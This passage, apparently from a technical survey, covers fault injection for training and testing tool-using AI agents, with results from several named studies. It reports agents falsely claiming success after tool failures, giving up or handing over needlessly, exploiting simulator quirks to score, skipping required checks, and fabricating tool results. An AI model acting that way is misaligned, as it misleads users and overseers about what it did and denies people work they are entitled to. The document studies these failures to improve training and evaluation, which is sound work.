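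Real failures also tend to cluster. If 5% of calls fail because of outages that last for a whole rollout, only about 5% of rollouts are affected, and every call to the service in those rollouts fails. Independent draws would spread the same number of failures over 46% of rollouts. An agent trained only on scattered failures would learn that a retry usually works. To reproduce an outage, the program should make all the tools that depend on the same service fail together.

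A realistic fault rate can leave too few faults for training. At 0.1% per call, about 83% of groups of 16 rollouts with 12 calls each would contain no fault. Raising the rate of explicit failures does little harm, because the agent sees the error before it reacts, and the best reaction depends much more on what such an error usually means than on how often it occurs. However, the share of errors that a retry fixes should stay realistic. If 90% of real 503 errors disappear on a second attempt but only half do in training, the agent may learn to give up too early.

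Silent failures are different because the agent must decide whether to check for them without knowing that anything is wrong. With the figures from the earlier refund example, checking is worthwhile only if more than 2.5% of refunds fail silently. If the real rate is 1% but the developer sets it to 10% in training, checks are worthwhile in training but waste effort in real use. Developers should therefore keep the rate of silent failures much closer to the real one.

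The faults also have to suit the tool. The Strands Agents guide recommends network errors for external APIs, timeouts for slow or overloaded services, and execution errors for tools that run locally. *Agent-Reflex* groups the errors it collected into eight families, injects only those that fit the tool, and balances them so that the agent sees enough of the rare ones. The errors then no longer occur in their natural proportions, which is reasonable for explicit failures if the agent can tell them apart.

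Rates based on a few observations are very uncertain. In the lamp project, technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, which gives a 90% interval of 27% to 85%. Ahmed and Khalil calculate that narrowing the interval to about ±10 percentage points would take around 65 cases.

The specified failure rate can also differ from the rate the agent encounters. Ahmed and Khalil wanted every simulated technician to be late as often as the real ones, but their data file set that rate for only one of them. The technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises. Audits didn't catch the mistake because each technician behaved as the file specified. Similarly, in an API setup, a fault rule for `refund_order` might not cover a second refund tool that the agent prefers. Developers should count the failures in finished rollouts as well as check the settings.

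### Three recovery scenarios

If faults are purely random, an agent that sensibly retries after a timeout may hit another fault and fail the task, while an agent that retries everything may succeed by luck. Chen and colleagues address this by deciding before each training rollout what kind of recovery is possible.

| Scenario | What the program blocks | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| S1: original route works | Nothing | Retry after a transient failure |
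| S2: another tool is needed | One of several equivalent tools | Switch to a tool that still works |
| S3: nothing works | Every route that could complete the task | Stop and report or escalate the problem |

Many benchmarks have only one tool for each job, so an agent couldn't switch to another if that tool were blocked. Chen and colleagues therefore add five tools to the original 16 in a retail benchmark. One of them, `search_product_by_name`, finds the same information as `get_product_details`, which requires a product ID. The program randomly selects which of two equivalent tools to block, so the agent can't succeed by always preferring the same one.

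On top of these scenarios, the program injects random faults into calls to tools that aren't blocked:

| Fault | Chance per call | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 6% | A message that the request timed out after 30 seconds |
| Rate limit | 5% | Status code 429 |
| Server error | 5% | Status code 500, 502 or 503 |
| Malformed response | 4% | Unreadable data |
| Authentication error | 3% | Status code 401 or 403 |
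| Schema drift | 3% | A message about an unknown or missing field |
| Partial data | 5% | A normal response with important fields left empty |
| Stale data | 4% | A normal response with an outdated status |
| Factual error | 5% | A normal response with plausible but wrong values |

The first six are explicit failures and account for 26% of calls, while the other three are silent and account for 14%. The remaining 60% of calls go through unchanged. The algorithm works as follows:

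1. Before the rollout, the program blocks the tools that the scenario requires. They stay blocked until the rollout ends.
2. When the agent calls a blocked tool, the program returns a blocked response without running the call.
3. For any other call, the program checks two limits. By default, it injects at most five random faults per rollout and at most two in a row on the same tool.
4. If neither limit applies, it draws one of the nine faults or no fault, using the probabilities above.
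5. For an explicit fault, it returns the error without running the call. For a silent fault, it runs the call and alters the response.
6. If there is no fault, it runs the call and returns the normal response.

Blocked calls don't count towards the limits, so a long series of random faults can't make a solvable task impossible. This makes it much easier to tell whether the agent chose the right kind of recovery.

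Some details would still teach agents habits that don't suit real services. Outside the blocked tools, all nine faults are transient, including authentication errors and schema drift, so an agent that receives a 403 or unknown-field error can often succeed by repeating the identical call. With a real service, it would usually need new permissions or different arguments. A developer can fix this by making these two faults last until the agent does something that would resolve them.

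The limit on consecutive faults creates another pattern. After two random faults in a row on one tool, the next call always has no random fault, so three attempts are always enough unless the tool is blocked. Varying the limit between rollouts would make this harder to exploit. Blocked tools should also return the same messages as transient failures, at least some of the time, so the agent can't tell from the wording whether a tool is blocked.

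In CRITICTOOL's tests of service failures, by contrast, Huang and colleagues return the same error whenever the agent repeats the call, so a retry never works. The reference solution still begins with a retry, which is sensible because the agent can't know in advance that the error will persist.

S3 needs particular care with an emulator. Chen and colleagues rely on a list of every route that could complete the task, and if the list misses one, the "impossible" task is solvable. An emulator can also create a new route by accident. For example, if the program blocks both tools that look up orders, the agent might try a general search tool, and the emulator might invent the order details. The program should therefore tell the emulator which information no tool should return.

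### A payment that succeeds before the timeout

Suppose the agent calls `charge_payment(order_id="88214", amount=49.90)`. The service charges the card, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent reads `504: request timed out`. It would read the same message if the request had never reached the service.

| What happened | What the agent reads | Amount charged | Amount charged after a successful blind retry |
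|---|---|---|---|
| The request was lost | `504: request timed out` | 0 | 49.90 |
| The reply was lost | `504: request timed out` | 49.90 | 99.80 |

A careful agent looks up the order's payments before retrying. Some services also accept an idempotency key, a unique label that the client sends with the original request and with any retry. The service matches the label and returns the original payment instead of charging the card again.

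The standard faults described above don't reproduce a lost reply. ADK returns an injected error before the emulator or the real tool handles the call, and the timeout in Strands Agents cancels the call. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a retry after an explicit failure can never duplicate an action in their design, and that they don't simulate requests that fail after partly taking effect. An agent trained on such faults would learn that it can safely repeat a payment after a timeout, and that checking first whether the payment went through is a waste of effort.

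With the same costs as for the refund check, the lookup is worthwhile only when the payment actually went through in more than 2.5% of timeouts. With standard timeouts, that share is zero.

To simulate both cases, the program needs a ledger, which is a record of every payment that has actually gone through:

```
fault = schedule.draw("charge_payment")
if fault == "request lost":
    return TIMEOUT
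payment = ledger.charge(order_id, amount, key)
if fault == "reply lost":
    return TIMEOUT
return emulator.write_response(payment)
```

For each payment, the ledger stores an ID, the order number, the amount, the time, the idempotency key if there is one, and whether the agent received the reply. If the agent reuses a key, `ledger.charge` returns the existing payment. The ledger should be ordinary code, because a language model that updates the record itself could omit a payment whose reply the agent never received.

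When the agent looks up its payments, the emulator must answer from the ledger. The transcript contains only a timeout, so an emulator that relied on it would probably report that no payment exists, and the agent would pay again. A grader that read only the transcript would then find one successful payment and give full reward for a double charge.

The same problem can arise by accident. *Agent-Reflex* injects faults by replacing a tool's true response with a failure. If a payment tool has already run, the charge goes through even though the agent sees an error. Silent faults can also lead to double charges, because the program alters the response after the call has taken effect. For example, an agent may repeat a completed payment that comes back as "pending".

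### Rewarding an agent that cannot finish

The grader needs the ledger and the scenario as well as the transcript. For the payment task, a reasonable set of rewards would be:

| What happened | What the agent tells the customer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One charge, which the agent confirmed | The payment went through | Full |
| Two charges | Anything | None |
| No charge, and every route was blocked | The payment could not be made | Credit for an honest stop |
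| No charge, but another route was open | The payment could not be made | None |
| No charge | The payment went through | None |
| One charge with a lost reply, and all lookups were blocked | The payment may have gone through, so don't pay again yet | Credit for an honest stop |

In the last case, the agent can't find out what happened, so the best it can do is explain the uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues give no credit for stopping correctly in S3. An agent that doesn't complete a task receives

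0.3 × (required actions matched / total required actions) × repetition factor

The repetition factor falls to 0.5 after three identical calls and to zero after four, which discourages endless retries. But the formula doesn't account for what the agent tells the user, so two agents that make the same calls get the same reward even if one reports the failure and the other claims success. The instruction to stop comes from the agent's prompt and its exposure to blocked tasks, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that the agent learns to stop from the reward.

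They left out a reward for stopping because it could teach the agent to give up too early. Whether it would do so depends on what information the grader has. Suppose an agent hits an error, and there is a 25% chance that the task is impossible. If the task is possible and the agent keeps trying, it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake without noticing and earns nothing. Further attempts reduce the reward by 0.02, and an honest stop earns 0.8.

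| Grader | Reward for stopping immediately | Reward for trying the other routes first |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the scenario and credits a stop only if the task was impossible | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.63 |
| Credits any honest report of failure | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Only the second grader rewards giving up early. The program chose the scenario, so it can pass that choice to the grader without revealing it to the agent. The grader should also require that the agent tried the available routes before it stopped. Otherwise, an agent that refuses a task without making any calls would earn credit whenever the task was impossible.

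## Training agents on injected faults

Researchers have tried two ways of training agents to cope with faults. Some fine-tune the agent on transcripts in which a tool fails and the agent reacts well. Others inject faults into the agent's own rollouts and use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing the task anyway. Both approaches raised agents' scores on tests with faulty tools, but much of the gain often came from written advice the agent received while it worked. Few of the studies specified the faults in an emulator's prompt.

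### Learning from recovery examples

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) created more than 50,000 transcripts for supervised fine-tuning. About 80% contain a failure and a recovery. The rest contain no failures, so that the agent keeps its ordinary skills.

The tasks and tools came from ToolBench. Each transcript was cut at the first tool error, and GPT-5 wrote the rest. GPT-5 received the task, the tools, the conversation so far, the error, and a dictionary of more than 55 failures with recommended responses. The recommended response to a 500 error, for example, is to retry with growing delays and give up after three or four attempts. For a 403 error, it is to stop and report the missing permission. GPT-5 marked each corrective step with the word "Recovery" and ended the transcript with either an answer or an explanation of why the agent could not finish.

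The training loss gives these steps extra weight:

loss = loss on the transcripts + λ × loss on the recovery steps

A larger λ makes the model imitate the recoveries more closely. The finished system also uses the dictionary when a tool fails, looking up the most similar failure and steering the agent towards the matching response.

Vuddanti and colleagues tested the system on a set of ToolBench-style tasks, injecting one fault into each. The table compares three versions of each model: one trained only on successful transcripts, one trained on PALADIN's data but without the lookup, and the full system. The last measure is the share of failures after which the agent did not falsely claim success.

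| Model | Measure | Successes only | PALADIN, no lookup | PALADIN with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Failures recovered | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| | Tasks completed | 47.3% | 42.7% | 78.7% |
| | No false claim | 65.5% | 57.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Failures recovered | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| | Tasks completed | 57.4% | 57.3% | 78.4% |
| | No false claim | 68.4% | 65.1% | 82.6% |
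| Qwen2.5-14B | Failures recovered | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| | Tasks completed | 60.4% | 66.3% | 79.5% |
| | No false claim | 67.9% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | Failures recovered | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 56.8% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| | No false claim | 80.8% | 73.3% | 88.7% |

The full system did best on every measure, but the recovery examples had mixed effects without the lookup. Compared with training on successes, they helped three of the four models recover from far more failures, but only two completed more tasks, and three of the four made more false claims of success. So the examples taught most of the models to attempt a recovery, but the models seem to have needed the lookup to be honest when a recovery failed.

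In these experiments, GPT-5 wrote the training transcripts, simulated the tools in the test and graded the outcome, following guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. An agent may therefore score well just because it imitates GPT-5's style of recovery. The paper also gives two figures for Gemma's task completion, 78.4% and 87.4%.

Vuddanti and colleagues report that the system also works on errors missing from the dictionary. But apart from the second Gemma figure, the scores they quote for these errors are the same as the main results, so they're weak evidence that the system generalises.

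### Mixing clean and faulty rollouts

Reinforcement learning lets the agent find its own reactions to a fault, but too many faults can leave it with few successes to learn from. Developers therefore often start with easy rollouts and make them harder over time.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *ZeroSearch*, which trains an agent to answer questions with a search tool. A language model plays the search engine, and a few words in its prompt determine whether it writes useful or noisy documents. The fault therefore comes from the emulator's prompt. The probability of noisy documents at training step i of m is

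pᵢ = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

with b = 4 by default. If the probability rises from 0 to 50%, for example, it is only about 17% halfway through training and 30% after three-quarters. When Sun and colleagues reversed the schedule, so that the documents improved over time, the trained agents did worse.

This supports an easy-to-hard order, but the evidence comes from noisy documents rather than outages. The simulated search engine always returns results, so the agent never has to tell the user that it could not search. The agent can ignore a poor result or reword the query, but rewording doesn't help when the service is down.

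*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyAgent, whose tools are real code in an executable environment. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites some of the tools' outputs into error messages, truncated results, misleading information or results padded with irrelevant detail. It also makes some simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded.

As with *Agent-Reflex*, the tool has already run by then, so an error message can hide an action that took effect.

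Training starts without noise. For each kind of noise, Chen, Cai and colleagues measure how much it lowers the success rate:

gap = success rate in clean rollouts − success rate in noisy rollouts

When the gap falls below 0.05, the noise becomes harder and affects a larger share of rollouts, up to 50%. The noise therefore gets harder only as the agent adapts, whereas ZeroSearch follows a fixed schedule.

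The rule has two weaknesses. First, a small gap can mean either that the agent handles noise well or that it rarely succeeds. With success rates of 5% in clean rollouts and 2% in noisy ones, the gap is only 0.03, and the rule would increase the difficulty. Second, the gap is hard to measure precisely. One of the paper's two configurations uses 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each, so each half of the batch contains 256 rollouts. If their outcomes were independent, the standard error of the gap could be as large as 0.044, almost the size of the threshold. Averaging the gap over several batches would reduce this error.

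The table compares NoisyAgent with GSPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on. The GSPO baseline trains only on clean rollouts. The scores are averages over six domains, including retail, airlines and food delivery.

| Model | Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 25.9% | 29.9% |
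| Qwen3-32B | None | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Noisy training added 4 to 5 points on the noisy test and 1 to 2 points on the clean one. For both models, clean training accounted for more than half of the total improvement on the noisy test. An agent that is better at the task has more chances to succeed despite a fault.

Chen, Cai and colleagues then removed parts of the method for the 8-billion-parameter model on food-delivery tasks:

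| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean rollouts only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Clean and noisy rollouts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Training with noise in every rollout was worse than training with none, even on the noisy test. Keeping clean rollouts in the mix made a much larger difference than raising the difficulty gradually. The gradual schedule's 1.5-point difference amounts to about six successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be chance.

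None of these versions separates tool noise from user noise, and the noisy test contains both, so some or all of the gain could come from handling vague users better. An experiment with only tool noise would settle this.

The tests are also close to the training conditions. The paper's main text describes synthetic training tasks, but its training details list τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks that supply the test tasks. The clean-trained agents had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two kinds of training is still informative, though it is weaker evidence about new tasks or other kinds of faults.

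### Comparing rewards across clean and faulty rollouts

GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. When training mixes clean and noisy rollouts, a developer can put all the rollouts for a task in one group or separate the clean ones from the noisy ones. NoisyAgent separates them, so each rollout is scored only against others of its kind.

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. The four clean rollouts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the four noisy ones earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. In a single pooled group, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. In separate groups, the means are 0.75 and 0.25, and both standard deviations are about 0.433. The noisy success then has an advantage of

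(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

| Rollout | Advantage, pooled | Advantage, separate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With separate groups, the rare success under noise gets more weight and failures there get a smaller penalty. With pooling, the four noisy rollouts have an average advantage of −0.5, only because their task was harder. Over many rollouts that shift would largely cancel out, since training cannot make every reaction to an error less likely at once. In a small group, though, the shift adds variance to the update, and a sensible reaction in a failed rollout gets a larger penalty.

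Separate groups have drawbacks too. If all four noisy rollouts fail, their advantages are zero, and the agent learns nothing from them. A rollout also gets the larger advantage if it succeeds by luck, for example because the fault hit a call whose result the agent didn't need.

Chen, Cai and colleagues did not compare keeping clean and faulty rollouts in separate groups with pooling them. Chen and colleagues, who created Bench2Robust, pool eight of each and also report better recovery, so separate groups are not essential.

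### Advice in the prompt and learned recovery

Bench2Robust, the Amazon framework from the previous section, injects faults by fixed rules. Chen and colleagues first used it to test seven existing models on ten sets of tasks. The success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points. In the other, it rose by 6 points, but that set had only 50 airline tasks and the increase is within the range of chance.

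Models that performed well with reliable tools could still do much worse when faults were injected. GLM-4.7 completed 89.5% of telecom tasks without faults and 68.4% with them. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the smallest model tested, had the largest drop, on a set of retail tasks, and Chen and colleagues chose it for training.

They trained it on 937 retail tasks and tested it on another 402. During training, the agent's prompt contained recovery notes, which the paper calls Bayesian Tool Memory. The notes have three parts:

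- A list of alternative tools, with any differences in the data they return.
- Rules, such as retrying a failed tool at least once and handing over to a human only after trying the alternatives.
- For each tool and type of error, an estimate of how often the agent still completes the task after that error.

The estimate comes from counts. If α stands for recoveries and β for failures, each including a small starting value, then

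estimated recovery rate = α / (α + β)

With starting values of 1 each, 6 recoveries and 4 failures would give 7 / 12, or about 58%. This number describes how whole rollouts end. It doesn't show that a retry works 58% of the time, because the agent may have recovered in some other way.

The notes are used during training because an untrained agent rarely recovers, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen reactions that occur in its rollouts. With the notes, the agent retries and switches tools often enough for these reactions to be reinforced. Chen and colleagues also start with tasks that need only a retry, then add tasks that need another tool, and finally add impossible tasks.

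They tested the agents with and without the notes. "Extra tools" means that the agent also had the five alternative tools that Bench2Robust adds.

| Model | Notes in the prompt | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | No | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| 4B, untrained | Yes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| 4B, trained | No | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
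| 4B, trained | Yes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| 8B, untrained | No | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| 8B, untrained | Yes | 57.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| 8B, trained | No | 56.8% | 37.4% | 42.2% |
| 8B, trained | Yes | 59.4% | 41.4% | 44.6% |

With the original tools, training raised the 4B model's success rate under faults from 20.1% to 26.4%. Adding the notes without training raised it to 36.9%, and combining the two raised it to 40.8%. Performance without faults stayed about the same. As with PALADIN's lookup, advice at run time raised the success rate more than training did, and it is much easier to try.

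Some of that advice would be hard to get in real use. In these tests, Chen and colleagues updated the recovery estimates after each task based on whether the benchmark scored the agent as successful. A deployed agent often gets no such score. However, most of the benefit doesn't depend on the updates. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 tasks, fixed notes raised the untrained model from 23.2% to 37.8%, and updated notes raised it to 41.6%.

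When only 5% of calls had an injected fault, instead of the default 40%, the trained agent with notes still did better than the untrained agent without notes, completing 62.2% of tasks compared with 53.2%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the training.

The agent's training carried over only weakly to other domains. Without notes, the retail-trained agent gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three tasks out of 200) on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. The change on telecom tasks was within the noise.

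The results also don't show how much of the learned improvement comes from the faults themselves. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and GRPO left the success rate under faults within a point of the untrained model's. But the full method differs from them in several ways, including the notes and the curriculum, and no version was trained on the same faults without notes. Each trained model also comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

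### Recovery without runtime failures in training

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, found that an agent can get better at handling runtime failures without seeing any in training. Their method, ToolRL-DR, changes the agent's input before the rollout starts but doesn't alter any tool's response. It adds typos to requests, rewords tool descriptions, inserts a second tool with the same name, or gives a tool a misleading name. It makes some of these changes with fixed rules and others with a language model.

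The study trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 4,000 examples with injected faults and compared it with a public model trained by the same recipe on clean examples. In the test, the agent's first call returns a fixed error message, and only its next call is scored.

Failures lowered the clean-trained model's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points and the ToolRL-DR model's by 23.1. The difference of 8.4 points is about 27% of the original gap. But the gap alone hides an important comparison, which becomes visible when the accuracies are set out for untrained models as well:

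| Model | Training | No failure | After a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 57.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Clean, reinforcement learning | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 51.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Clean, reinforcement learning | 62.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Clean, supervised | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Clean, reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 32.3% |
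| Qwen2.5-3B | ToolRL-DR, all examples altered | 64.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ToolRL-DR, half altered | 65.8% | 42.6% |

For all three models, clean reinforcement learning improved accuracy when no calls failed and slightly reduced it after a failed call. Each reduction is small enough to be chance, but the pattern is consistent with the concern that clean training can weaken recovery. Clean supervised training reduced accuracy after a failed call far more, from 37.1% to 2.1%. Part of that drop may come from a general habit of not making a second call after a tool responds, because every test with a failed call requires a second call.

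The untrained 3B model had a gap of 23.7 points, almost the same as ToolRL-DR's 23.1. So ToolRL-DR may mostly have avoided the damage from clean training, although its accuracy after a failure was 4 points higher than the untrained model's.

Zhou and colleagues explain the improvement differently. They suggest that the altered examples taught the agent to retry more persistently. Their failure counts allow a partial check, because there were 1,194 tests with a failed call:

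| Next step after the failure | Clean training | ToolRL-DR, all altered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

The ToolRL-DR agent made another call in 954 tests, up from 814, and the accuracy of those calls rose from 47.4% to 51.6%. At 47.4% accuracy, the extra calls would have produced about 66 more correct answers. The actual increase was 106, so roughly three-fifths of the gain came from calling again more often and the rest from better calls.

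That supports the first half of the explanation. It doesn't show persistence, because the agent had only one chance to retry. Many of the wrong calls may also be unrelated to the failure, since the same agent chose a wrong call in about 36% of tests without a failure. The same breakdown for the untrained model would show whether ToolRL-DR taught the agent to retry or just preserved an existing tendency.

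Better recovery from faults can mean fewer tool calls as well as more. On noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent made 11.4 tool calls per rollout, compared with 13.7 for the clean-trained agent. Chen, Cai and colleagues also looked at 23 tasks that NoisyAgent completed and the untrained model did not. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the necessary information but never carried out the final action.

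### Wrong lessons

An agent that learns to retry can end up mostly repeating calls. When Chen and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the repetition rate rose above 80%. NoisyAgent trained for 100 steps without this penalty, but it limited noise to half of the rollouts. Developers should track repeated calls during training, whichever safeguard they use.

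The untrained models had the opposite problem of giving up too early. In one Bench2Robust task, the first lookup returned unreadable data, and the untrained agent immediately transferred the customer to a human, although it could have tried a lookup by email. With faults, the untrained agent's rollouts fell from 11.9 steps to 10.3, while those of the trained agent with notes rose from 12.3 to 13.4.

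Training on impossible tasks could bring the problem back, even though Bench2Robust doesn't reward stopping. The share of rollouts ending in a handover rose from 23.7% before impossible tasks were introduced to 33.3% afterwards. Impossible tasks made up at most 25% of the mix, so some handovers must have come from other tasks, which the agent could have completed unless there was another reason to hand over. Chen and colleagues use the handover share only to monitor training.

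Supervised examples can teach stopping more directly, because the transcript can end with an honest explanation. But they can also teach false remedies. In PALADIN's dictionary, one response to a denied request is to refresh the credentials and synchronise the system clock. The next message confirms that this worked, without any call to a tool that could do it. An agent trained on transcripts with this success bias in the recovery might claim to have made checks it cannot make.

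Agents can also learn patterns in the simulator, such as the short-lived authentication and schema errors in Bench2Robust. With notes in the prompt, training added 10.2 points on tasks with authentication errors and 12.5 on tasks with schema errors, compared with 5.6 for timeouts. Part of the gain on authentication and schema errors may come from retrying requests that a real service would keep refusing. AgentRobustBench gives full credit for such retries, while PALADIN's dictionary describes retrying with invalid credentials as futile.

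A related risk is that the agent memorises the error messages. Bench2Robust tests agents on held-out tasks but uses the same nine kinds of fault as in training, so its results can't rule this out. NoisyAgent's errors probably vary more, because a language model writes them. ToolRL-DR never saw the test messages in training, so memorisation cannot explain its improvement. Developers can reduce the risk by reserving some error messages and fault types for testing.

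### Faults requested in an emulator's prompt

None of these studies used reinforcement learning with an emulator prompted to produce timeouts, outages or denied permissions. ZeroSearch has the most similar training method, but its faults are poor documents. PALADIN covers the most similar faults, which a program chooses while GPT-5 emulates the tools, but its training is supervised.

Some of the evidence should also apply to errors generated by an emulator. An agent sees only the text of a response, so a 503 error has the same effect whether a program or an emulator generated it. The benefits of keeping clean rollouts and adding recovery advice also don't obviously depend on the source of the error.

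The frequency and timing of the faults are less certain. If the emulator is prompted to fail 5% of calls but fails only 1%, the share of 12-call rollouts with at least one fault falls from 46% to 11%. The emulator might also fail the calls that look difficult or suspicious, and the agent could then learn to expect faults only on those calls. These studies also don't show whether an emulator's later responses stay consistent with a failed call, for instance by showing that a refund never went through. A direct test would train two agents on the same tasks with the same intended fault rate, one with faults requested in the prompt and the other with faults injected by a program, and then compare them on real code with failures that neither had seen.

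## How to test whether the agent handles failure

A test of recovery has to separate how well an agent copes with faults from how good it is at the task. If an agent completes 48% of its tasks when tools fail, the faults may have lowered its completion rate by 2 percentage points or by 40. Testers can measure the drop by running the same tasks with and without faults and comparing the results task by task.

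### Running the same tasks twice

1. Choose tasks that the agent has not trained on, with tools that are real code acting on stored data. For each planned fault, record whether the agent can still finish.
2. Run every task clean from a saved starting state. Pass the calls through the fault-injecting program with its faults switched off.
3. Restore the starting state and run the task again with one planned fault. Keep the prompt, step limit and agent software the same.
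4. Log whether the fault occurred, and repeat both runs with several random seeds.
5. Score the stored data and the agent's final message as well as the transcript.
6. Repeat a smaller set of tasks on real software.

Step 2 shows whether the program itself disturbs the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) included this control when injecting faults between agents and real tool servers that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Step 4 matters because 55 of the study's 450 fault-injection runs never encountered a fault, in some cases because the agent called no tools. Including those runs lowered the average drop in score from 67% to 60%.

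The prompt has to be the same in both conditions because a warning about unreliable tools could also make an agent distrust correct results, and only the clean runs would reveal that. It also helps to mix the order of the runs, as *Outcome Monitors* (2026) did when comparing agents with and without advice. Otherwise, a change in the model provider's service could affect one condition more than the other.

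Some faults and error messages should appear only in the test:

| Fault in the test | Example | What a low score here would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Type and wording from training | `503: service temporarily unavailable` | The agent has not learned to recover |
| Type from training, new wording | `{"ok": false, "reason": "backend overloaded"}` | It has memorised the message |
| New type | A list that stops after 50 orders | The skill does not transfer to this fault |

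The test also needs tasks that the agent cannot finish, and each should be paired with a solvable version that begins with the same error. For example, `refund_order` could return a 403 in both versions, while a tool for requesting approval works in only one. An agent that always gives up, or never does, will then fail one of the two.

The emulator used for training is poorly suited to the final test because the agent may have learned patterns specific to it. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) instead used an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Agents had to read files, create exactly one issue, write a report and check the result. The software was real, but a program injected the errors, so the test did not include naturally occurring outages.

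Testers should also read some transcripts to check the test software. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a flaw in ToolMaze, a benchmark discussed below. When a model wrote several calls in one reply, the software ran only the first but kept all of them in the history. The skipped calls therefore looked as if they had run, which might have misled the model into reporting results for them.

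### What to score

| Measure | What to count | Which runs |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The stored data and the answer are correct | Solvable tasks |
| Correct recovery | The agent retried, switched tools or stopped, as the fault required | Runs in which the fault occurred |
| Honest report of failure | The agent said what it could not do or confirm | Runs in which it could not finish |
| Fabrication | The agent asserted a result that no tool returned | All runs, clean ones included |
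| Duplicated side effects | An action took effect twice, such as a second charge | Runs with actions that change data |
| Needless retries | The agent repeated calls that could not help | Runs in which the fault occurred |

A test for fabrication needs a baseline of runs without faults, which the published results of Kaynar and colleagues lacked. Iannillo and colleagues looked for answers that sounded right but had little or no support from tools, and counted 27 in 450 runs with faults and 21 in 450 runs without them. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. *ToolFailBench* (2026) helps to distinguish agents that skip a tool from those that ignore its result or invent its output.

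An honest failure report deserves credit in a test, as in a training reward, only if the agent had no way to finish. Gupta compared two messages that agents could receive when they tried to stop early. One listed the unfinished steps and ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. The other was neutral and only offered another turn. GPT-4o mini completed 124 of 216 runs with the first message and 142 with the neutral one. In all 20 pairs of runs where only the neutral message led to success, the obstacle was a rate limit lasting one or five seconds. Agents that received the first message honestly reported the limit and stopped, although they only had to wait.

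An agent can also reach the correct final state while skipping required checks. In Gupta's main experiment, 318 of 1,879 runs with known outcomes reached the correct state but failed the full requirements. All but one of them lacked a required read or a valid final check. Even in clean runs with the neutral message, GPT-4.1 reached the correct state in all 32 observed runs but met every requirement in only 17.

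### Why completion rewards blind retrying

Suppose a test has 100 payment tasks. The first call times out in 80 of them, 60 because the request was lost and 20 because the reply was lost. In the other 20, the account isn't allowed to take payments, and there is no other way to complete the task.

Agent A repeats the call until the call works or it runs out of steps. Agent B looks for an existing payment before retrying and stops when permission is denied. In four of the lost requests, B's lookup also fails, so B tells the customer that the outcome is unknown.

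| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A payment exists at the end | 80 | 76 |
| Customer charged twice | 20 | 0 |
| Honest report that it could not finish or confirm | 0 | 24 |
| Ran out of steps | 20 | 0 |

If a task counts as complete whenever a payment exists, agent A scores four points higher than agent B, even though A charged 20 customers twice. Requiring exactly one payment would lower A's score to 60, but B would still get no credit for its honest reports.

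Retries need their own count too. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, the paper that introduces ToolMaze, measure wasted effort after a fault as

recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed / calls made)

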